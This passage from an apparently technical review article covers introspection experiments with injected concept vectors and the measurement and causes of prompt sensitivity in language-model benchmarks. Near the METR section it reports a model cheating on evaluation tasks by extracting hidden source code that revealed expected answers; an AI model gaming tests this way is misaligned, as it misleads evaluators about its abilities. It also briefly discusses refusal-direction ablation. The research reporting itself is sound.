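The researchers then replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. Under 16 of the 24 prompts, random vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The largest increase from random vectors was 10.9 points, under a prompt where concept vectors added 45.1. So the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the increase from concept vectors.

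A random vector of the same size may still change later computation much less than a direction the model uses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a stricter control, in which the random vector is scaled until it changes the model's output as much as the real intervention does. This match is hard to achieve. Ferrara came within 1.1% of the target in one model but overshot it by 41.2% in another, and matched the random vector only in size for six other models.

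### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can avoid a bias towards "yes" by replacing the yes/no question with a forced-choice test, in which the model selects which of several sentences contains the injection. If the injection raises every option's score by the same amount, the highest-scoring option stays the same.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences and injected a vector while it read one of them. In each set they moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for "1" or "10" could not raise the model's average accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. The model identified the right sentence in up to 88% of trials when the injection was at layer 2, but accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond about layer 8.

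They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, compared with 50% for guessing. For two options, signal detection theory gives the accuracy of an unbiased observer as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability, so 83% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. The model could therefore use information about the injections when asked to compare them, even though it had shown no sensitivity in the yes/no test.

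Hahami and colleagues traced this information through the network. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads at layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. The correct answer then became clearer over roughly the next 15 layers, while the disturbance faded. Late injections left too few layers for this process.

*Introspection via localization* used a similar test with five sentences and found above-chance accuracy in models with about one billion parameters or more. Larger models generally did better. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, reached 98% at its best layer, though on only 50 predictions. The post describes high accuracy on this task as impossible to fake.

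A reader's control experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B revealed a different problem: asking the model which sentence was "abstract" identified the altered sentence at least as well as asking where the thought was. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so injecting them may have made a sentence seem more general. Asking which sentence the model preferred gave chance accuracy, which shows that the injection doesn't make the model choose the altered sentence for every question.

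Forced choice rules out a bias towards "yes", but the model may be responding to a change in what the sentence seems to mean rather than a change in its own processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss related work in which models could not reliably distinguish altered activations from matching changes to the input text. They reply that changing the text also changes the activations, so the models may have had access to the change in activations but attributed it to the wrong source.

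### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald used questions much closer in form to the question about injected thoughts. They asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers the model said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Their factual controls had shown little of this bias, so a model can have a bias towards "yes" that appears only with questions about injection.

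They then focused on layers where the model said "yes" mainly about itself. At layer 30 with a strong injection, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and accepted the story about the cow in 16.3% of its coherent answers. At that layer, it detected injected thoughts 53.9% of the time on average. Much of that detection rate may therefore come from a willingness to accept strange claims during an injection, but this willingness doesn't explain all of it.

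The model's wrong guesses suggest that this remainder contains little information about the concept. Of 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 were "apple", whichever concept the researchers had injected. When they removed the vector before the answer, correct naming dropped sharply but detection did not. This is consistent with the claim in *Introspection or entropy?* that an active vector supplies the name, but it does not support the claim that detection also has no basis.

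Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the computation behind detection in Gemma3-27B. The base model answered "yes" about 42% of the time without an injection and about 40% of the time with one, which is the pattern expected from pure response bias. The instruction-tuned model had no false alarms under several prompts and detected a moderate share of injections.

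One possible explanation was that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". To test it, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. A single "yes" direction could produce detection in at most one of the two cases, but the model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. The researchers traced this to internal features that promote a default "no". Other features switch these off when they respond to a disturbance.

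Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training had been hiding an ability to detect injections. The model did become much more willing to report injections, but it may not have become more sensitive to them. After the change, d′ was about 1.8. Before the change, d′ would have been 1.1 if the true false-alarm rate was 1%, but about 1.9 if that rate was 0.1%. In the second case, a lower criterion alone could explain the rise in detection.

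Other results are negative. Ferrara tested eight open models with more than 78,000 measurements, comparing real interventions with sham ones. The models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a random real trial scores higher than a random sham trial, so 0.5 is chance. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task reached a d′ of 5.15, which shows that the scoring method could register success. A simple classifier reading the activations also identified the interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't convey. Qwen's results look almost the same under the plain question. A null result with one set of questions may not hold for another.

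Even results for the same model conflict. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's rule that the model must also name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that this model named the concept correctly in up to 12.9% of trials. Layer choice may explain part of the difference. One of the post's searches covered layers 70, 90 and 100, while Lederman and Mahowald had their best result at layer 30 and their lowest detection rate at layer 70.

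The question is even less settled for Claude, because no comparable log-odds or mismatch results exist for it. Participants in the discussion of the Llama post noted that only someone at Anthropic could run the mismatch test on Claude. The evidence from open models supports the limited claim that some models, under some prompts, can use information about a disturbance in their activations. Researchers still disagree about how much of any given "yes" comes from that information, and whether the model represents the disturbance as something that happened to itself.

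### Questionnaires on personality and opinions

Response bias can also affect questionnaires that ask models about their personality or opinions. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose a questionnaire measures extraversion with ten statements, and a model answers every one with 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If eight statements describe an extravert and two describe an introvert, reversing the scores for those two gives an average of 3.6, and the model looks mildly extraverted. With five statements of each kind, the same answers average 3.0, so the apparent extraversion came from the mix of statements.

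The order of the options can have a similar effect. Suppose a model supports a policy 70% of the time when "support" comes first and 40% of the time when "oppose" comes first. The log-odds of support are 0.85 and −0.41. If preference and position add in log-odds, the average, 0.22, is the preference, equivalent to 56% support. Half the difference, 0.63, is the effect of coming first, which is almost three times as large as the preference. Testing both orders separates preference from position. Hahami and colleagues similarly swapped the injection strengths between their sentences.

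The controls in the Qwen experiments show that answers to opinion questions can change for irrelevant reasons. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked six questions on which the model was undecided, including whether pineapple belongs on pizza and whether social media is bad for mental health. Concept injections changed the probability of "yes" by up to 8.0 points. A vector derived from a harmfully fine-tuned version of the model raised it by an average of 16.6 points on these questions, but by only 2.0 points on questions about introspection. Looking only at the opinion questions, someone could mistake the increase for a change of attitude.

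Reversed statements and swapped options remove known biases, but they don't show that the remaining answers reflect a stable trait. In an injection experiment, researchers know which trials contain an injection, so they can calculate the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). They have no record of a model's true opinion to compare with its questionnaire answers, so they can't calculate H, F or d′. They need evidence outside the questionnaire, such as whether a model that describes itself as cautious also makes cautious choices in other tasks.

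## What prompt sensitivity is, how it is measured and how large it is

Some of the prompt changes in the introspection experiments also changed the question, but a change in score shows prompt sensitivity only if the task stays the same. Even then, the score may change for other reasons, and a definition of prompt sensitivity has to separate these from the effect of the prompt.

### Items, prompts and repeated runs

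Suppose a model answers a set of test questions, or items, under several prompts that all pose the same task. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Y can vary because some items are harder than others, because the prompt changes, or because the model answers the same prompt differently on different runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, write the total variance as a sum of these three parts:

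Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | item)] + E[Var(E(Y | item, prompt) | item)] + E[Var(Y | item, prompt)]

E stands for an average. The first term, item difficulty, measures how much items differ in their average results over all prompts and runs. The middle term, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the results for a single item differ between prompts after averaging over repeated runs. The last term is noise between runs of the same prompt. Sampling error is separate from all three, since it limits how precisely anyone can estimate them.

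A model is therefore prompt-sensitive on an item if its probability of answering correctly differs between prompts that pose the same task. A switch from one wrong answer to another also shows sensitivity to the prompt, but this definition does not count it because Y stays at 0.

Romanou and colleagues count an edited question as the same task if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of edit, which could, for example, damage a question's logic by splitting the phrase "greater than". It found only five failures. The rule should also exclude edits that supply any part of what the test is supposed to measure, since printing the answer at the top of the prompt would satisfy it as written.

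### Four borderline edits

A typo usually doesn't change the task, because "the ice meltde" can only mean "the ice melted". But a typo in a number can change the correct answer, so Romanou and colleagues didn't add typos to equations or mathematical expressions. If half the words in a question contain errors, the correct answer stays the same, but the model has to decipher the text before it can start on the problem.

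Replacing the option letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 is harmless if the instructions and the scorer change too. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) treat letters and Roman numerals as equivalent labels and adjust the instructions to match. But numbered labels can make replies ambiguous when the options themselves contain numbers. If option 1 is "2 moons" and option 2 is "1 moon", the reply "2" could mean either option.

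Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt gives the model no information about the subject of the question, but it often leads the model to write out intermediate steps, which it can then use. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites the phrase as a small edit that may activate abilities a model already has. Whether the phrase changes the task depends on the ability being tested. It is a legitimate change of prompt if the test is whether a model can solve arithmetic problems at all, but it changes the task if the test is whether the model can solve them without written working, much as handing out paper would change a test of mental arithmetic.

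Saying that a task is possible is harmless before a chemistry question, but it reveals part of the answer to a puzzle that may have no solution. In a yes/no detection test, it can simply add to a bias towards "yes". The document in the Qwen experiments encouraged the model and also explained how information could travel through it. Including the document leaves the task unchanged only if the test measures whether the model can use internal information, rather than whether it can work out unaided that such information exists.

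### Measuring it on four items

The following invented results illustrate what the usual measures detect. The model answers each of four items once under each of four prompts, and it would give the same answer if a prompt were repeated.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
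| Item 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% | average 0.125 |

The spread is the best prompt's score minus the worst prompt's, here 50 points. It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two prompts' scores and tends to grow as evaluators try more prompts. Chance also inflates it. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and an evaluator tested each on a different random set of 100 items, the expected spread would be about 15 points.

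The standard deviation of the four scores is 17.7 points. It uses every prompt and is less affected by one extreme score than the gap between the best and worst prompt is. The two measures can differ widely for the same model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites results for Llama-2-70B-chat in which the standard deviation across prompts was 15.6 points and the gap was 45.5 points.

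The variance split is calculated from individual answers. Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between the items' averages, which are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, account for 0.125. The other 0.125 is the average variance within an item, so the prompt's share is one half.

If the results for item 4 were 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, the changes on item 3 would cancel those on item 4. Every prompt would score 50%, so the spread and the standard deviation would both be zero. The prompt share would still be one half, because whether the model gets two of the four items right would still depend on the prompt. The average alone would make the model look perfectly stable, but a user who needs the answer to item 3 would get it only with prompts A and B.

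The prompt share doesn't distinguish these two cases, but a measure proposed by Sadrieh does:

interaction fraction = 1 − (spread of average scores ÷ average spread on single items)

In the original table, both spreads are 50 points, so the fraction is 0. With the changed row, it is 1 because none of the variation on single items appears in the average scores. Sadrieh measured this fraction in four fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found an average of 54% over 11 datasets. On HellaSwag it was about 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every item.

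The model gets item 2 wrong under every prompt, so the item adds no within-item variance. A model that failed every item would therefore look perfectly stable. For this reason, Sadrieh also calculates the variance over only the items that the model solves under at least one prompt, which raises it from 0.125 to 0.167 in the table.

When the purpose of a test is to compare models, evaluators can ask whether a new prompt changes their order. Spearman's rank correlation does this for n models, where d is the change in each model's rank:

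ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With six models, a swap between two neighbours gives 0.94.

### FormatSpread and the 76 points

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar and colleagues. They wrote a grammar of plausible prompt formats that vary the separators, spacing, capitalisation and option labels but not the words of the question. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst formats without running every format on every item. It uses the first half of its evaluations to look for the best format. In each round, it randomly draws a possible accuracy for each format based on the results so far, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates its estimate for that format. It uses the second half to look for the worst format in the same way.

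In an extreme case, the spread for LLaMA-2-13B, released in 2023, reached 76 points on one task. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread over models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, a commercial model of the same period, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

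*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a few-shot prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

### Brittlebench

These figures are for models that are now several generations old. The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* tests six open models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. It edits prompts in four ways: damaging words, such as with typos and stray spaces; padding with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines; adding material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal; and paraphrasing. The table shows average accuracy for four of the eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompts.

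| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Worst of three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 45.3% |

The headline drop of up to about 21% is the 21.6 points, half of its original score, that Llama-3.1-8B lost when five quotation marks were added to each end of the question. Claude's largest loss was 6.5 points, from extra runs of spaces, and GPT-5's was 9.3 points, from typos. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and it slightly helped Llama-3.1-8B. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models to read.

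The typo column shows results on badly damaged text, since by default the software selects words with 50% probability and then characters within them with 50% probability. Some of the other drops may come from wrongly formatted answers, because the scorer accepted only an option inside a special answer tag. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% on the questions padded with quotation marks, well below what guessing should give on most multiple-choice tests.

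On tests where the model writes its own answer, an edit to the prompt can carry over into the output. Damaging words in the prompts cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run even where the intended logic was intact. But Llama-3.3-70B gained 11.8 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, when the prompts included added material.

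A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be small, because one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change. Without worked examples, the rank correlations, which show how much the order moved, ranged from 0.63 for padding with blank lines to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. So some edits only swapped models that were close in rank, while others rearranged much of the list. This matters for any claim that a larger model beats a smaller one.

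Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of a prompt from noise between runs. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item whatever the wording, a single run under each of four prompts might give 1, 0, 1, 0, the same pattern as item 4 in the table above. Running each prompt several times would distinguish this noise from a real prompt effect. The shares also depend on the chosen edits, and a harsher set would raise them for every model.

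The results for GPT-5 come from its minimal reasoning setting. It scored 74.0% on the original questions, below Qwen3-32B's 81.5% and much lower than one would expect from a leading commercial model. The results are fair evidence of how GPT-5 performs at that setting, which many evaluators use to save money, but not of how it performs at its best.

### Models that reason before answering

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typos reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, more with reasoning set to high than with it off, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to notice and correct a typo. They replaced one character with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words, a much lighter edit than the Brittlebench default, and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off, from 90.8% to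 81.5%, and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping adjacent letters instead lowered accuracy by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 points with it set to high.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random selections of items and edits, the results typically varied by less than one point. Extra words alone were not the problem either, since inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm to the smaller open models in the same experiments.

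However, some of these typos may have changed the task. Most failures on GSM8K involved damaged numbers, and a reader can't always work out the correct digit from context the way they can with a misspelt word. This could exaggerate the overall losses, but it doesn't readily explain why the reasoning mode lost more.

Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step slightly reduced its average loss from three kinds of word damage, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The two experiments do not support the idea that reasoning reliably removes prompt sensitivity.

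### Does sensitivity vanish once a task is easy?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that sensitivity mostly reflects how hard a task is for a model. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging the tone of film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each item appeared in 24 configurations that varied in wording, worked examples, sampling temperature and random additions to the text. An item counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

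Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure across model-dataset combinations. On the film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97%, and 81% to 94% of items were robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become consistent on a task as they master it, and that researchers may not need to spend so much effort measuring robustness separately.

Part of this relationship is expected, because a model that nearly always gives the right answer also nearly always gives the same answer. To show that this does not fully explain the relationship, they compare the results with a random baseline, which assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every item and in every configuration. At an accuracy of 97%, 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of items would then be robust. For the film reviews, the baseline is between 33% and 54%, far below the observed figures.

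But items are not equally hard, and this makes the baseline too easy to beat. Suppose a model always solves 90% of the items and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, independently in each configuration. Its accuracy is 95% and about 90% of its items are robust, while the baseline predicts 29%. The model beats the baseline by 61 points although its results on a tenth of the items are completely unstable. If results on an item are independent across configurations, equal difficulty gives the lowest expected share of items solved in all 24 for a given accuracy, because x²⁴ is convex and any differences in difficulty raise its average. Beating the baseline is therefore mainly evidence that some items are easier than others.

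Comparison with the baseline does show that the models' failures were clearly more concentrated than if each item had failed in exactly one of the 24 configurations. In that case, accuracy would be 95.8% and no item would be robust, while the baseline would predict that 36% of items were.

The correlation does not depend on the baseline, but with only six datasets it may largely reflect differences between easy and hard ones. Models with similar accuracy could still differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, yet 78% of items were robust for the larger model and 56% for the smaller. Some of the inconsistency is also not prompt sensitivity as defined above, because changing the temperature affects the noise between runs but not the prompt.

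These findings seem to conflict with Brittlebench, where prompts accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: the models have reached similar levels on the content of these tests. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because prompts can account for a larger share of the variance even when fewer answers change. If a model always solves 96% of items and solves the other 4% under half of the prompts, prompts account for 51% of the variance, but only that 4% of items ever changes. If another model always solves 40%, never solves 40% and solves the remaining 20% under half of the prompts, prompts account for only 20% of the variance, yet five times as many items change. High accuracy is thus a reasonable sign that most answers will stay the same when the prompt is reworded, but the remaining errors may still depend on the prompt.

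### Alignment tests

Alignment tests measure tendencies such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than ability. Many of their questions have no answer key, which makes it harder to decide whether an edit has preserved the task. Presenting a request as hypothetical, for instance, may make a different response appropriate. Evaluators also need to repeat the original prompt many times to see how much the score varies without any edit. Early evidence suggests that rewording can shift sycophancy scores by more than repetition does, but the direction of the shift often differs between models and tests.

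Some safety tests change the situation on purpose. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests whether 12 models adapt when the context of a scenario flips. The average rate of brittle responses was 32.4% on safety scenarios and 15.1% on commonsense questions. This failure is close to the opposite of prompt sensitivity, because the model doesn't adapt to a change that matters. A model could do well on rewording tests by ignoring small differences in the text, and for the same reason miss a small difference that should change its decision.

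### People are sensitive to wording too

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gave people and language models the same text classification tasks, with the same changes to the instructions. Substituting other labels or label formats shifted the answers of both groups. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than they affected models.

Comparing models with people can help with the borderline cases. If new labels also change people's answers, the labels may have changed the meaning of the task, and the model's shift is weaker evidence of a fault. An edit that changes a model's answers but not people's probably didn't change the task. The comparison isn't decisive, because people have biases too and may react to wording that shouldn't matter.

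## Why a small edit can move a score so far

A small edit can change what the model answers, or it can change how the scorer marks an answer that is still right. To tell which happened, an evaluator can save the model's outputs under each prompt and mark them all again with a different scorer. If the score gap between the prompts closes, the first scorer caused it, but if the gap remains, the model's answers probably changed.

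### Right answers that the scorer misses

Hua and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates per benchmark. On the multiple-choice tests, they scored four open models in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the options and by having a judging model read the written answers. With probability scoring, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This average matches the best result from probability scoring, so it appears that Gemma-2 could answer the questions under every template and that its low scores under some of them came from comparing probabilities.

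The ranking of the four models also became steadier. When the judge did the marking, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping just two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so at least 60% of template pairs must have produced the same order.

Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer. Its rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's. Judges can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own ARC-Challenge answers, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

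Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. This is more convincing for average scores than for single answers, which can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the questions were marked the same way under every template. Greedy decoding had removed random variation between runs, so the template changed whether the model answered correctly on the other 48%.

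Probability scoring can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh points out that the right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others. The text the model would write may still change a great deal, and may not follow the instructions.

Changing the scoring rule can change a result even when the prompt stays the same. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

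| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An edit could therefore change the time horizon by changing how often the model cheats, even if its programming ability stayed the same.

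### Items near the threshold

Even when the answers change, the model's probabilities may have shifted only slightly. Let g be the log-odds of the right answer against the most likely wrong one. With greedy decoding, or when a scorer compares option probabilities, an answer counts as right if g is above zero. If a new prompt adds δ to g on every item, the items where g was between −δ and 0 change from wrong to right, and the rest are scored as before.

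Suppose a test has 100 items with two options each. On 40 of them g is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, and on the other 60 it is far from zero. A new prompt that adds 0.5 to every g raises the score by 40 points, although the average probability of the right answer on those 40 items rises only from about 44% to 56%. If the evaluator had sampled the answers, the expected score would have risen by about 5 points. When a jump has this cause, the items that flipped were close to a tie, and most of the jump disappears if the evaluator averages probabilities instead of counting right answers.

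In a detection test, such a shift can look like a new ability. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −1 on every trial with an injection and −4 on every trial without one. With greedy decoding, the model always answers "no", so its balanced accuracy is 50%. If a new prompt adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, the model answers "yes" after every injection and never otherwise, so its balanced accuracy is 100%. But the injection raises the log-odds by 3 under both prompts, so the model separates the two kinds of trial equally well, which an evaluator who looked only at the answers would miss.

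On ordinary multiple-choice tests, a uniform shift usually changes the score less. An edit may make the model more likely to choose "A", whatever the correct answer is. The model then gets more items right where the answer is A and loses some of the others. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, many of these changes cancel.

### Letters, positions and common wordings

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might favour an option regardless of the question. It may prefer a token, such as "A" because it is more common in English than "D", or a position, such as the last one because the model has just read it. The experiment placed the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and some models tended to avoid D. D was always last, so the results could not show whether the token or the position was responsible.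 Relabelling the options without reordering them would separate the two effects.

Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position matters more. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment that moved the letters to different positions and found that the letters had the larger effect, but it also cites researchers who report a preference for the most recent option. The preferred option also varies between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), models from the ChatGPT and Llama series most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

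A scorer with access to the model's probabilities can correct for a letter preference by dividing each letter's probability by its average over many items. Suppose a model gives A an average of 34% and the other three letters 22% each. On one item it gives A 36% and B 30%. Dividing by the averages gives 1.06 for A and 1.36 for B, so the corrected answer is B. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applied this correction to answers that changed when the options were reordered. The changing answers became less concentrated on the favoured letters, but they changed almost as often as before. Letter preference therefore seems to affect which letter an unstable answer changes to more than whether it changes.

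Common words and phrases can have a similar effect. Sadrieh describes a method that replaces the question with a meaningless entry such as "N/A" and records which answer the model still favours, since that preference can't come from the question.

### Misreading the task

A short prompt may not make the task clear. Suppose a prompt consists of "The plot made no sense" and "Answer:", and the scorer compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The model may give most of its probability to remarks about the plot. Both labels are then very improbable, and the result depends on whatever makes one slightly more probable than the other.

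*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found this pattern in real prompts. Minimal prompts often gave the labels probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%. Adding instructions often raised these values, and adding worked examples almost always made them high. Prompts with higher label probabilities were more accurate and often varied less. But some prompts did well despite low label probabilities, so a low value suggests but doesn't prove that the model misread the task.

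A single worked example removes much of the variation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which prompt sensitivity in most models fell most between zero examples and one, with smaller reductions from further examples. Qin and colleagues suggest that one example is enough for the model to understand the task.

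### A trained default

Training can also teach a model to give a standard answer to certain questions, such as denying inner states, even when its activations contain information to the contrary. Two results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would fit this explanation. The "yes" signal weakens in Qwen's last layers, and under all 24 prompts, including those where the model almost never said "yes", their readout contained at least 0.52 bits of information about which concept they had injected.

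Macar and colleagues looked for where the default "no" came from in OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with versions available from each stage of training. The base model and the version trained on sample responses both often claimed to detect an injection whether or not there had been one. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. After it, false alarms fell to almost zero and the model detected some injections. When Macar and colleagues trained the earlier version on only the better responses, it still could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. So in this model, the stage that produced the default "no" also produced the ability to detect injections, rather than hiding an ability the base model had already shown.

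To test for a default, researchers can weaken it and check whether correct reports increase more than false ones. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B increased both, so the result was ambiguous. Macar and colleagues got a clearer result by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points without an increase in false alarms. A general readiness to say "yes" does not explain this gain well, though the training may have taught the model something new as well as weakening the default.

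Rewording the question to sound less technical does not reliably get around the default. The vague framing helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when Macar and colleagues described injections as "strong associations" or something "on the tip of your tongue". Requiring the fixed format "Detection: Yes/No" suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

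### What happens inside the network

These explanations leave open how two prompts with the same meaning come to produce different probabilities. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the activations that such prompts produce in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. If Δh is the difference between two prompts' activations at some layer, and it is small, then the log-probability of an answer y changes by approximately

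Δ log P(y) ≈ ∇ log P(y) · Δh

The gradient, ∇ log P(y), measures how strongly the log-probability responds to each activation. Under this approximation, the change cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths:

|Δ log P(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y)‖ × ‖Δh‖

In Llama3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖, the distance between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still grew. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which most layers bring pictures of the same class closer together.

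A high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's activations to length one before measuring distances, which limited those distances to at most 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling, and it may partly reflect longer activation vectors in later layers.

Their intervention gives more direct evidence. They replaced one prompt's activations at a chosen layer with the other prompt's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log-probability of the right answer was 2.49 without the intervention, 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the network, and 0.73 when they intervened three quarters of the way through. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a later replacement leaves less of the first prompt's computation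 in place. Still, the result at the earliest point suggests that later layers don't fully correct differences that arise early.

A difference of 2.49 means that the right letter is about 12 times as probable under one prompt as under the other, but the model may still give the same answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. Stopping there may make every letter less probable without changing their order. Consistent with this, Liu and Chu found that the log-probabilities of wrong options changed about as much as those of right ones. They also found that, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did, but this doesn't show that the answers changed.

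They also found that typos usually altered the activations more than changes in spacing or punctuation did, and that paraphrases altered them least. Typos split familiar words into different tokens, which may help explain why they did more harm than paraphrases in Brittlebench.

Qin and colleagues looked for instability in how a model combines words. They masked words in the question and options and measured v, the log-odds of the right answer given the words that remained. The joint effect of "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, is

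I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

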